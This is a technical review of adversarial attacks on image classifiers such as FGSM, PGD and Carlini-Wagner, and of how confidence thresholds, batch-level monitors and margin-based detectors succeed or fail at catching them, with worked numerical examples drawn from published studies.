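A shallow softmax network is a linear classifier followed by a softmax. A maxout network has several layers, and each of its units outputs the largest of several linear functions. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, which would be conspicuous in a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this value for MNIST by noting that nearly all of its pixels are either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. They rescaled the CIFAR-10 images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

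These figures are mean confidences rather than AUROCs, but they still limit how many wrong answers a confidence threshold could have caught. The maxout network's wrong answers fell short of full certainty by 2.4 percentage points on average. An answer below 0.90 falls short by more than 10 points, so fewer than 24% of the wrong answers can have been below that threshold. The same reasoning gives a limit of 34% for the CIFAR-10 network. The shallow softmax network's mean was only 79.3%, so a threshold could have caught a much larger share of its wrong answers.

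Training on FGSM images made the attack succeed much less often, but the remaining mistakes still had a mean certainty of 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Networks trained with noise misclassified 86% to 90% of the FGSM images, with mean certainties above 97%.

In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) repeated the MNIST attack on a small convolutional network over a range of ε. Accuracy was 98.63% on clean images, 84.62% at ε = 0.10, 60.20% at 0.15, 27.89% at 0.20 and 1.72% at 0.30. If images misclassified at one ε stay misclassified at larger ones, these figures also show roughly where the images crossed the decision boundary. At ε = 0.15, about 61% of the errors were images that had crossed in the last third of the step, and many of those should still have been close to the boundary. At ε = 0.30, the share was only 27%. A certainty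 threshold should therefore catch a larger share of the errors at ε = 0.15 than at 0.30.

One test image used by Hummel and colleagues, a 7, had a certainty of 0.9986 before the attack. At ε = 0.15, the network labelled it a 1 with a certainty of 0.7069. They call this answer "confidently wrong", but a certainty threshold of 0.75 would have flagged it. If only those two classes matter, the attack lowered the margin of 7 over 1 from about 6.6 to −0.9. If the margin fell at a constant rate as ε increased, the image crossed the boundary at about ε = 0.13 and would have been labelled a 1 with a certainty above 0.999 by ε = 0.30.

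### Certainty as the step grows

In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) measured how certainty changes with ε across the 6,466 distinct designs in NAS-Bench-201, a collection of image classifiers that share an overall plan but differ in the operations inside a repeated block. They ran FGSM against every design on CIFAR-10 at 11 values of ε, from 0.1/255 to 1 (the full pixel range), and recorded the mean certainty of right and wrong answers separately. The best design classified 94.68% of clean images correctly, but at ε = 1/255, one step on the 255-step pixel scale, no design classified more than 69.24% correctly.

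As ε increased, the networks' certainty in their correct answers fell. For wrong answers, it rose up to some value of ε and then fell.

The linear example explains everything except the final fall. Images that keep the right label have lost part of their margin. FGSM raises the loss for the true label, so images that are already misclassified, including those that have just crossed the boundary, move deeper into the wrong class. As more images cross the boundary, they start with certainties near 0.5 and lower the mean certainty of misclassified images. Since that mean rose anyway, the movement deeper into the wrong class must have had the larger effect at first.

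In the linear model, once an image has crossed the boundary, the output only becomes more certain as ε grows. Real networks can behave differently because FGSM computes the gradient's signs only at the original image, and the gradient may point in another direction further away. Most image networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Such a network is linear only until the next unit switches on or off. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) found that networks were approximately linear for small changes near the image. *Random Directional Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates geometrically how a longer step along the original gradient can pass over a peak in the loss and end at a lower value than a shorter step would.

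*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) shows this kind of overshoot on Inception-v3, with ε between 1 and 40 on the 0–255 pixel scale. As ε grew, attacks that took many small steps soon succeeded on every image, but FGSM's success rate declined when ε was large. Some images misclassified after a medium step must therefore have been classified correctly after a longer one. To return to the correct class, an image must cross a decision boundary again, and certainty is low there.

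At the largest ε, 255/255, clipping makes every pixel with a non-zero gradient either fully dark or fully bright. The original photograph affects these pixels only through the signs of their gradients, and the network has to classify a pattern unlike anything in its training data.

The mean certainty of wrong answers can also fall without any existing wrong answer becoming less certain. Suppose two images in the linear model start with margins of 1 and 6. At ε = 0.35, only the first is misclassified, with a certainty of 0.989. At ε = 0.40, its certainty rises to 0.995, but the second image is also misclassified, with a certainty of 0.57. The mean therefore drops to 0.78. Jung and colleagues averaged over all the wrong answers of each network, and these averages alone cannot distinguish this effect from overshoot.

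Certainty can keep rising as the perturbation size ε grows. Goodfellow and colleagues traced the ten logits of a maxout network for one handwritten 4 as they varied ε. The logits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends, the wrong labels were stable over a wide range of ε, and the predictions became more extreme as ε grew.

### The dispute over linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues offered the derivation as both an attack and an explanation. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and that designers chose units such as ReLU and maxout to keep them nearly linear, which makes them easier to train.

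In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and they developed a method for finding every point where a straight line between two images crosses from one piece to the next. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece, but they found many pieces between the two. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as a random direction of the same length, so the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

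Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that the explanation would still hold if neighbouring pieces had nearly the same slope, because crossing many of them would then hardly matter. To test this, they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path to the altered image, and found an average error of more than 250%. They concluded that the linear approximation describes the network poorly in these regions.

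Hummel and colleagues' results support that conclusion for larger steps. They also ran projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each, while keeping the total change to each pixel within the same ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that FGSM is guaranteed to find the best possible change if the gradient is constant throughout the permitted range, in which case PGD could not improve on it. At ε = 0.02, accuracy was almost the same under PGD (97.58%) as under FGSM (97.67%). At ε = 0.15, PGD cut accuracy to 32.47%, while FGSM cut it to 60.20%.

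FGSM can change the label even when the gradient is not constant. The margin only has to fall far enough overall along one direction, so the gradient can vary in length on the way and change a great deal in other directions. The loss is curved even in the two-class linear example. At ε = 0.25, the linear approximation predicts a loss of 1.37, whereas the true value is 2.97. The attack is still the best possible because the approximation gives the correct sign for every component of the gradient.

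In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) studied fully connected networks with random weights. They proved that, as the number of inputs grows, the probability that a single step along the gradient flips the sign of the output approaches 1, while the length of the step relative to the input approaches zero. Their proof requires the network to be approximately linear only along the gradient, not throughout the neighbourhood of the image, so such attacks can work without linearity in every direction. The result does not establish how trained classifiers respond to FGSM, because networks with random weights correspond to networks before training, and the step is proportional to the gradient rather than to its signs, which FGSM uses.

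Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in the image. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) likewise reports that the loss becomes more linear around each image when training uses PGD attacks with more steps. The worked example suggests how linearity could cause the vulnerability even though these more robust networks are more linear. The fall in the margin depends on the size of the weights, so a perfectly linear network with small weights is hard to attack. In the example, halving the weights while keeping the starting margin at 1 would move the boundary from ε = 0.064 to 0.128.

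Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed a network that became non-linear during training, which stopped FGSM from working. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 images altered by FGSM. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero. The loss had become so irregular near each image that FGSM's single step no longer found the errors, though PGD still did. A low success rate for FGSM is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe.

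Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is no consensus on why adversarial images exist. They propose another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. The argument about certainty does not depend on the cause, because it requires only that a fixed step can change the label and that the attack does not stop at the decision boundary.

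### Networks that respond only near their training data

Unlike the other networks in the 2014 table, the radial-basis network had very low certainty on the FGSM images it got wrong. In this network, the probability of a class is high only near that class's central point and shrinks towards zero with distance in every direction. The network got 55.4% of the FGSM images wrong, but its mean certainty on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. Ten softmax probabilities cannot all be below 0.1, so these figures must come from a separate probability for each class. With a mean of 1.2%, at most a tenth of the mistakes can have had a certainty of 12% or more, so a certainty threshold would have worked well on this network.

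The network was also a much weaker classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that radial-basis units do not tolerate any significant transformation of the image and so generalise poorly. They tried to build deeper versions, but every network that resisted the attack had a high error rate even on its training data.

Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, avoided some of these difficulties by using an ordinary deep network to compute features and measuring distances only in the last layer. Their training loss pulls each image towards its own class and pushes it at least a fixed distance away from the others. The network rejects an image if even the nearest class is too far away. On MNIST, it classified images accurately and resisted several attacks, with a small loss of accuracy.

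In a toy problem with points in a plane, rejecting softmax answers with a certainty below 0.9 removed only strips along the decision boundaries. Large areas with no training data kept high certainty, but the distance rule rejected those areas too. Low softmax certainty indicates that two classes have similar scores, not that the input is unfamiliar, so a certainty threshold misses an FGSM image that lies far from both the boundary and the training data.

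Grezes (2023), in *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, applied the idea to every unit in a network. He multiplied each unit's usual output by

exp(−(squared distance from the unit's centre) / σ²)

so that the unit falls silent when its input is far from the centre. With a large σ the extra factor is close to 1, so an existing network can adopt these units without changing its behaviour on ordinary images. Further training with a penalty on σ² then shrinks the region in which each unit responds. When all the units are silent, all ten logits are zero and softmax gives every digit a probability of 0.1.

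Grezes ran FGSM on 10,000 MNIST images and counted an attack as successful if the network gave a wrong label with a certainty above 0.5. The ordinary network was vulnerable at every ε. The converted network without retraining was about as vulnerable at small ε, but it rejected every attacked image above a certain ε. After 100 more passes through the training data with a strong penalty on σ², this converted network rejected all the attacked images even at the smallest ε, a change of one grey level per pixel. It still classified 97% of the unaltered validation images correctly.

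However, the retrained network would probably also reject a digit with a little harmless noise. Grezes mapped its outputs around one digit, in both the attack direction and a random direction, and found that it made no prediction anywhere except at the original image. He was puzzled that such a network could still recognise new digits and left the question to future work.

He also tested a Bayesian network, which draws its weights from a probability distribution and combines the outputs from many draws. FGSM images made for the ordinary network fooled it only when the change exceeded 1/32 of the pixel range. The Bayesian network still gave many highly certain outputs on the most distorted images, which the Gaussian networks rejected. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian network, because the attack used the ordinary network's gradients.

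The Gaussian units did less well on a harder task, recognising single spoken words in one-second recordings. PGD fooled the networks that used them as reliably as it fooled the ordinary network. A large FGSM step probably overshoots the small region in which the units respond, while PGD's many small steps can find an input inside it that the network misclassifies. Most of the Gaussian networks resisted the Carlini-Wagner attack better than the ordinary network, but one that Grezes had converted and then retrained for 21 passes did not.

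## Monitoring a whole batch of predictions for FGSM images

Applying a certainty threshold to each image separately misses any FGSM image whose certainty is typical of clean images. A monitor can instead compare the certainties of a batch of recent images with those from earlier clean images. This can work even when no single image stands out, because random differences between images average out over a batch.

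Suppose a score averages 0.70 on clean images with a standard deviation of 0.15, and an attack lowers every score by 0.05. If the scores follow a bell curve, the AUROC for single images is only 0.59. But the average score of 100 images has a standard error of 0.015, so a drop of 0.05 is more than three standard errors. Fewer than one in a thousand clean batches would show a drop that large by chance.

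The advantage shrinks quickly if the attacker alters only a small share of the images. With 5% of the images attacked, the average falls by 0.0025, and a batch needs about 14,400 images for that drop to reach two standard errors. Halving the attacked share quadruples the number needed.

A batch test can also detect a rise in certainty. If FGSM has pushed most images far past the decision boundary, a threshold on each image's certainty accepts them, but certainty across the batch may be unusually high. Whether certainty rises or falls, the test does not identify which images were attacked.

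### Comparing whole distributions

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested this idea with 18-layer residual networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each of the ten softmax outputs, they compared the values on new images with those on clean images using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They raised an alarm if any comparison had a p-value below 0.005, which is the usual 0.05 divided by ten to correct for the ten comparisons.

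| Images in the batch | FGSM batches detected | All alterations, 10% of images altered | All alterations, every image altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 11% | 26% |
| 100 | 43% | 25% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 54% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 66% | 86% |

The FGSM column combines results from both datasets and from batches with different percentages of attacked images. The last two columns also include noise, rotations and missing classes. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that batches with only 10% altered images are hard to detect and may be better left to methods that look for single outliers. Across all alterations, a test that used the softmax outputs detected 70% of batches of 1,000, compared with 46% for a test that used only the predicted labels.

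Their test also found a significant difference between MNIST's own training and test images. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right compared with those in the test set, but this did not harm the classifier. A significant result therefore shows that the images have changed, though the change may be harmless.

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) compares the pixels directly, using maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference between two samples' averages over a chosen family of functions. On MNIST, the test detected the attack in all 200 repetitions with 50 FGSM images at ε = 0.275. Even with 500 images, it missed an attack on a decision tree that changed about one pixel per image. Mixing attacked images with clean ones weakened the test, as expected from the averaging argument.

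Other researchers found that the same kind of test missed adversarial images. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to three problems: the test used a fixed family of functions that was too limited, it was not tuned for sensitivity, and the attacked images were not independent of each other. The paper's corrected test detects the attacks. Dependence matters for any batch monitor. For example, 100 consecutive video frames may carry little more information than one photograph, in which case a standard error that assumes 100 independent images is far too small.

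### How Volatility in Certainty works

Hemmati, Ahmari and colleagues (2025), in *Volatility in Certainty (VC)*, reduce a batch to a single number that requires no labels. They take each image's probability margin, δ, and sort the margins from smallest to largest. For each pair of neighbours they compute

vcₖ = [ln(δₖ₊₁ / (δₖ + 0.000001))]²

where the tiny constant prevents division by zero. VC is the average of these values over the middle 60% of the sorted list. It is near zero when neighbouring margins are almost equal, and squaring gives large jumps most of the weight.

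The following two invented lists have the same average margin, 0.725.

| List | Sorted margins | VC |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.0050 |
| Ragged | 0.50, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54, 0.55, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.95 | 0.0348 |

Ten margins give nine ratios, of which the formula uses only the second to the eighth. In the smooth list, the squared logarithms of these ratios run from 0.0076 for 0.60/0.55 to 0.0033 for 0.90/0.85. In the ragged list, the jump from 0.55 to 0.90 contributes 0.2425, more than 99% of the total. The table divides by seven, the number of ratios used, whereas the published formula divides by 60% of the number of images, which is six here. With 1,000 images the difference is negligible.

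Hemmati and colleagues call δ a logit margin, although they subtract probabilities. Using probabilities instead of logits changes the result. With two classes, logit margins of 5 and 10 correspond to probability margins of 0.9866 and 0.9999. The squared log-ratio is 0.48 for the logit margins but 0.0002 for the probability margins, because softmax maps large logit margins to probability margins close to 1.

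If every margin halves, the network has become much less certain, but the ratios in the formula for VC barely change, so VC stays practically the same. VC also depends on batch size, so only batches of equal size are comparable. With ten times as many images from the same source, neighbouring margins are about ten times closer together, and VC falls roughly a hundredfold.

A small attack can change VC even if every attacked image falls outside the middle 60% that VC covers. Suppose an attacker alters 50 of 1,000 images and all 50 end up with very low margins. They fall in the bottom fifth of the list, which VC ignores, but they push the clean images up the list. The middle section then begins at about the 16th percentile of the clean margins instead of the 20th. If the clean margins are more spread out at that end, VC rises. Attacked images with very high margins would move the section the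 other way and could lower VC.

### What the correlations measure

Hemmati and colleagues trained a fully connected network (98.2% validation accuracy) and a convolutional network (99.4%) on MNIST, and a larger convolutional network (90.5%) on CIFAR-10. In one experiment, they applied FGSM to all 10,000 test images, raising ε from 0 to 0.030 in steps of 0.002. In another, they mixed images attacked with ε = 0.10 into batches of 1,000. They also tracked VC during training on clean images.

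| Experiment | Network or condition | Correlation of log(VC) with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All images attacked, ε up to 0.030 | MNIST, fully connected | −0.952 |
| | MNIST, convolutional | −0.994 |
| | CIFAR-10 | −0.850 |
| Some images attacked, ε = 0.10 | Both MNIST networks | about −0.94 |
| | CIFAR-10 | about −0.89 |
| Training on clean images | Accuracy above 50% | −0.878 |
| | Accuracy of 50% or less | −0.132 |

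In the first experiment, all the points for a network come from the same images at 16 increasing values of ε. Two quantities that both change steadily with ε will be strongly correlated, whatever causes the changes. For example, ε and ε² have a correlation of 0.96 over 16 evenly spaced values starting at zero.

Accuracy probably varied little on MNIST. The small convolutional network that Hummel and colleagues attacked lost only about one percentage point of accuracy by ε = 0.02. If the networks here behaved similarly, the correlation of −0.994 describes a fall of a point or two. A correlation also does not give the slope, so estimating accuracy from VC would require fitting a line to labelled, attacked images for each network.

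Hemmati and colleagues attribute the weak correlation early in training (−0.132) to unstable predictions and conclude that VC works best on a well-trained, confident network. This may be another limit, since a monitor matters most when accuracy has collapsed. But an attacked network is not the same as an untrained one, so the early correlation does not establish how VC behaves under a severe attack.

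### Counting the contamination

Hemmati and colleagues report that log(VC) differed significantly between clean and attacked sets at 5% contamination. They define contamination as a percentage, p, but describe replacing n = 0, 5, …, 100 images in sets of 1,000. Taken literally, contamination ranged from 0 to 10% in steps of 0.5 percentage points, and the 5% result refers to 50 attacked images. If the sequence was meant as percentages, 5% is still 50 images but is the smallest nonzero amount tested. If "5%" refers to n = 5, the true share is only 0.5%. The sequence has 21 values, but the paper reports 25 sets, so the number of sets at each level is unclear.

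A significant t-test also doesn't show that VC can reliably identify an individual attacked batch. Each batch has only one VC, so the test presumably compared many clean batches with many attacked ones. With 25 batches in each group, a difference in means of 0.57 standard deviations would be significant at the 5% level. If VC is normally distributed across batches, that difference gives an AUROC of only 0.66 for telling an attacked batch from a clean one. A monitor has to judge each batch as it arrives, and the paper gives no false alarm rate for that task. The paper also gives no evidence about single images, because an isolated image has no neighbours to compare with.

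Hemmati and colleagues tested no attack other than FGSM, and they did not test harmless changes such as noise or a new camera. Their results therefore do not show that a rise in VC indicates an attack rather than a harmless change.

All three networks were also trained with label smoothing of 0.1, which lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1. With ten classes, the standard formula sets it to 0.91 and the target for each other class to 0.01, a margin of 0.90. Without smoothing, many margins are so close to 1 that their log-ratios are almost zero. In a network like Jaeger and colleagues' vision transformer, where most certainties rounded to exactly 1, nearly all the values in the middle 60% would be tied, and VC would depend on rounding and the added constant. Whether VC would detect FGSM in ordinarily trained networks remains untested.

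### Would a simple average do as well?

The obvious alternative is the batch's average certainty, which estimates accuracy directly if the network is calibrated. However, *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) reports that a 101-layer residual network's average certainty exceeded its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on sketches. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues note that overconfidence often differs between common and rare classes, so they calibrate each class separately. Combining several scores calibrated this way cut the estimation error by 43% on their real-world classification tasks.

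Kalita and Singh estimated accuracy on corrupted photographs more closely from the share of answers whose certainty exceeded a threshold set on clean images than from average certainty. The mean error was 0.049 with the threshold and 0.091 with the average. When they used their consistency score instead of certainty in the threshold method, the error rose to 0.124. They also built an alarm for changed images, choosing its threshold on some corruptions and testing it on others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on changed and unchanged cases, was 0.94 with certainty and 0.91 with the logit margin.

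These figures do not show how either estimate performs under FGSM, and an error in accuracy cannot be compared with a correlation. But Hemmati and colleagues did not compute average certainty or entropy on their own batches, so there is no evidence that VC improves on them. The simpler measures are also more practical because they estimate accuracy in percentage points and their expected value does not change with batch size.

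But both can fail under FGSM. The next table uses the five images from the linear example, which had starting margins of 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8. The threshold of 0.73 is just below the lowest certainty before the attack, so the thresholded estimate starts at the true accuracy of 100%.

| ε | True accuracy | Average certainty | Share above 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 81% | 60% |
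| 0.60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |

At ε = 0.25, the thresholded estimate equals the true accuracy only because two errors cancel. It counts one highly certain wrong answer as right and one uncertain right answer as wrong. At ε = 0.60, every answer is wrong, but average certainty is higher than before the attack and the thresholded estimate is back at 100%.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), which introduced the thresholded estimate, proves that no method can estimate accuracy on unlabelled data in general without assumptions about the classifier or how the data have changed. FGSM breaks the assumption behind the thresholded estimate because it changes how often answers above the threshold are right.

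A more cautious monitor approves a batch only when there is evidence that accuracy has held up. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) combines twelve output measures, including certainty, entropy and the difference between the top two logits, to estimate the probability that each answer is right. It then compares the average probability on the new data with the average on labelled test data. The filter approves the new data only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that accuracy has fallen by more than a permitted amount. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", which can mean that accuracy has fallen too far or that the batch is too small to tell.

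On satellite images, the filter withheld approval in all of the roughly 8,400 trials in which accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points. Accuracy fell because the images came from new places and times, not because of an attack. Pouget and colleagues assume that users supply representative data and warn that someone could manipulate the images to get past the filter.

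## Carlini-Wagner images with the smallest possible change

FGSM moves every image by the same amount, so it can stop short of the decision boundary or go far past it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for the smallest change that gives each image a wrong label. The altered image normally lies just across the boundary, where certainty is about 0.5 or lower. A certainty threshold can therefore catch these images individually, even though C&W is usually considered the stronger attack because it needs less distortion.

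### The search for the smallest change

The attacker first picks a wrong class, t. In the Euclidean form of the attack, gradient descent then looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where x is the original image and

ℓ(x′) = max(largest logit of any class other than t − logit of t, −κ)

The first term is the squared distortion, the sum of the squared pixel changes. The loss ℓ is positive while another class leads t, zero when they tie, and negative once t leads. It stops falling when t's lead reaches κ, so a larger lead would add distortion without lowering the loss. Carlini and Wagner keep each pixel between 0 and 1 by writing its value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searching over w, which can be any real number.

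The constant c determines how much a change of label is worth compared with distortion. The two-class linear model from the FGSM section shows its effect. If all 784 weights have a size of 0.02, the most efficient change lowers the margin by 0.02 × √784 = 0.56 per unit of Euclidean length. For an image with a starting margin of 1 and κ = 0, the attacker has to choose the length r that minimises

r² + c · max(1 − 0.56r, 0)

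| c | Best length r | Margin left for the correct class | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | right |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.53 | right |
| 6 | 1.68 | 0.06 | right |
| 6.38 or more | 1.79 | 0.00 | tie |

When c is below 6.38, the optimal solution stops before the label changes. Above that value, it stays at the boundary however large c becomes, because the loss cannot fall any further. In this model, FGSM moves the image in the same direction because all the weights have the same size, so the two attacks differ only in how far they move it. With ε = 0.25, FGSM moves the image a Euclidean distance of 7.00, about four times as far as Carlini-Wagner, and ends with a certainty of 0.95 in the wrong label instead of 0.50.

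In a real network, a very large c makes the first descent steps follow the direction that lowers the loss fastest, almost regardless of distortion, so the search can end at an image further from the original than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that succeeds, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 descent steps each. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but found worse solutions. The smallest successful c gave a distortion within 5% of the best they could find for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.

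The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack is slower than FGSM, which needs a single backward pass. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) reports that C&W takes about five minutes per ImageNet image but can find adversarial images with at most half of FGSM's distortion.

### Why the loss uses logits

An attacker could try the same search with probabilities in place of logits, but softmax is almost flat where the network is very certain, whereas the logit difference falls at the same rate all the way to the boundary. In the two-class model, a small step at a margin of 8 changes the difference between the two probabilities about 750 times less than it would at the boundary. A value of c large enough to start moving the image would therefore be about 750 times too large once the image reached the boundary, and the search would almost ignore distortion.

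Carlini and Wagner found that real networks behave in much the same way. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target class's logit rose almost linearly, so its probability followed an S-shaped curve. For one poorly performing loss, the average gradient was about one millionth near the original image and one half at the closest adversarial image.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on 1,000 images. With randomly chosen target classes on MNIST, the logit loss, which uses the difference between the largest non-target logit and the target logit, succeeded on every image with a mean distortion of 3.47. The same difference computed from probabilities succeeded on only 44%.

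### What κ = 0 implies

With κ = 0, the loss reaches its minimum as soon as the target class's logit equals the highest logit of any other class. Raising it further would only add distortion, so the least distorted successful image has two nearly equal top logits. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* describes such images as "only just classified" as the target class, and Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, also place them close to the decision boundary.

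The next table gives invented logits for a photograph of a cat and two altered versions of it.

| Image | Cat | Dog | Truck | Label | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | cat | 0.999 |
| C&W with κ = 0 | 5.50 | 5.51 | 1.20 | dog | 0.499 |
| A long FGSM step | 2.00 | 9.10 | 1.50 | dog | 0.999 |

A threshold of 0.60 rejects the C&W image and accepts the other two, although the FGSM image has the wrong label as well.

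With more classes, certainty at the boundary can be much lower than 0.5. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes, and the two largest logits are equal and exceed each of the others by 5. Those two classes then have a probability of only 0.11 each, because the other 998 classes share the remaining 0.77.

The amount of distortion makes little difference to certainty. The mean distortion was 1.94 when Carlini and Wagner targeted the easiest wrong class for each MNIST image, and 6.03 when they targeted the hardest. Both searches stop at a tie between the target class and its nearest rival, so certainty should be at or below about 0.5 in either case.

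Actual C&W images lie near the boundary rather than exactly on it, because the search is approximate and can overshoot slightly. Image files also store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and rounding can move an image a little deeper into the wrong class or back into the right one. Carlini and Wagner ignore this restriction during the search and round afterwards, which they say slightly degrades the result. A detector should therefore have a threshold somewhat above 0.5.

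### How many unaltered images the threshold rejects

The threshold of 0.60 also rejects 390 of the 10,000 unaltered images, or 3.9%, in the invented set from the section on ordinary mistakes. These include 190 of the 9,500 images classified correctly and 200 of the 500 misclassified.

Suppose an attacker adds 100 C&W images, all with a certainty below 0.60. The detector now flags 490 images. Only 100 of these, or 20%, are attacked, so someone looking for attackers would have to sort through many false alarms. But 300 of the 490, or 61%, have wrong labels, so the detector is much more precise for someone who only wants to avoid acting on wrong answers.

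The share of unaltered images below the threshold depends on how certain the network usually is. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) reports that three networks had a mean certainty on ordinary images of over 99% for MNIST, 92% for CIFAR-10 and 75% for ImageNet. An image with a certainty below 0.60 is more than 0.40 short of full certainty. The average shortfall on MNIST is less than 0.01, so fewer than 2.5% of the images can be below the threshold. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 20% for CIFAR-10 and 62.5% for ImageNet. The true shares are probably well below these limits, but on ImageNet the mean alone cannot rule out a very high false positive rate.

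In the *Feature Squeezing* experiments, the researchers adjusted each attack's settings where they could to produce high certainty, because the images "would be easily rejected" otherwise. FGSM and two of the other attacks still often produced images with low certainty.

### Pang and colleagues' measurements

Pang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, measured how well certainty alone separated clean images from attacked ones. They trained 32-layer residual networks in the ordinary way on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then attacked them without trying to evade a detector. For the C&W attack, they ran nine rounds of binary search for c, with up to 10,000 steps in each.

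| Attack | Where it stops | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | after one step of fixed size | 0.797 | 0.715 |
| C&W, smallest change | just across the boundary | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| C&W, κ = 10 | once the wrong class leads by 10 logits | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| JSMA | as soon as the label changes | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| Iterative FGSM | after a set number of small steps | 0.889 | 0.000 |
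| Iterative FGSM towards the least likely class | after a set number of small steps | 0.984 | 0.164 |

Certainty was much better at detecting smallest-change C&W images than FGSM images on both datasets. Raising κ to 10 reversed this ranking, so the high AUROC depends on the attacker stopping at the decision boundary.

JSMA, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, supports the same explanation. It picks pixels greedily and tries to alter as few as possible, whereas C&W minimises Euclidean distortion. According to Carlini and Wagner, JSMA stops when the label changes or when it reaches its pixel limit. It shares its stopping rule with C&W, and its images were almost exactly as easy to detect.

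The iterative attacks gave very different results on the two datasets. No rule stops them at the boundary, so how far they go past it depends on the step size, the number of steps and the network.

Pang and colleagues calculated these figures only on images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. This leaves out ordinary mistakes, which tend to have low certainty and would add false alarms. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 7.13% of the test images. Even if all of these had lower certainty than every C&W image, including them would only lower the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.924. The real effect is probably much smaller, since many ordinary mistakes have a certainty well above 0.5.

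An AUROC of 0.995 also means that the detector must catch at least 90% of the attacked images at a false positive rate of 5%. If it caught fewer, the ROC curve would stay below 0.9 at false positive rates up to 5%, and the area under it could not reach 0.995.

Pang and colleagues also tested a kernel density detector, which checks whether an image's features lie close to those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.997 on FGSM images but only 0.953 on smallest-change C&W images, where plain certainty did better.

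*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reports a much worse result for kernel density. On CIFAR-10, the C&W image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases, so the method could not work there. The two papers used different networks, and Pang and colleagues set the kernel width separately for each training method, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Larger networks

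*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to any attack with a small enough limit on distortion. It uses the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the outputs can change as the image changes. An attacker who starts from a correctly classified image must use part of the permitted distance to reach the decision boundary, and only the rest can build a margin for the wrong class. That margin therefore cannot exceed the permitted distance multiplied by the fastest rate at which the margin can grow. A detector that rejects every image whose margin is below this bound catches every successful attack within the limit, whatever algorithm produced it.

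The number of false positives depends on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. In the linear example it changes by at most 0.56, so an attacker limited to a distance of 0.5 can achieve a margin of at most 0.28, which corresponds to a certainty of 0.57. If the margin could change by 20 per unit of distance, the margin threshold would have to be 10, and even an image with a certainty of 0.9999 would be rejected.

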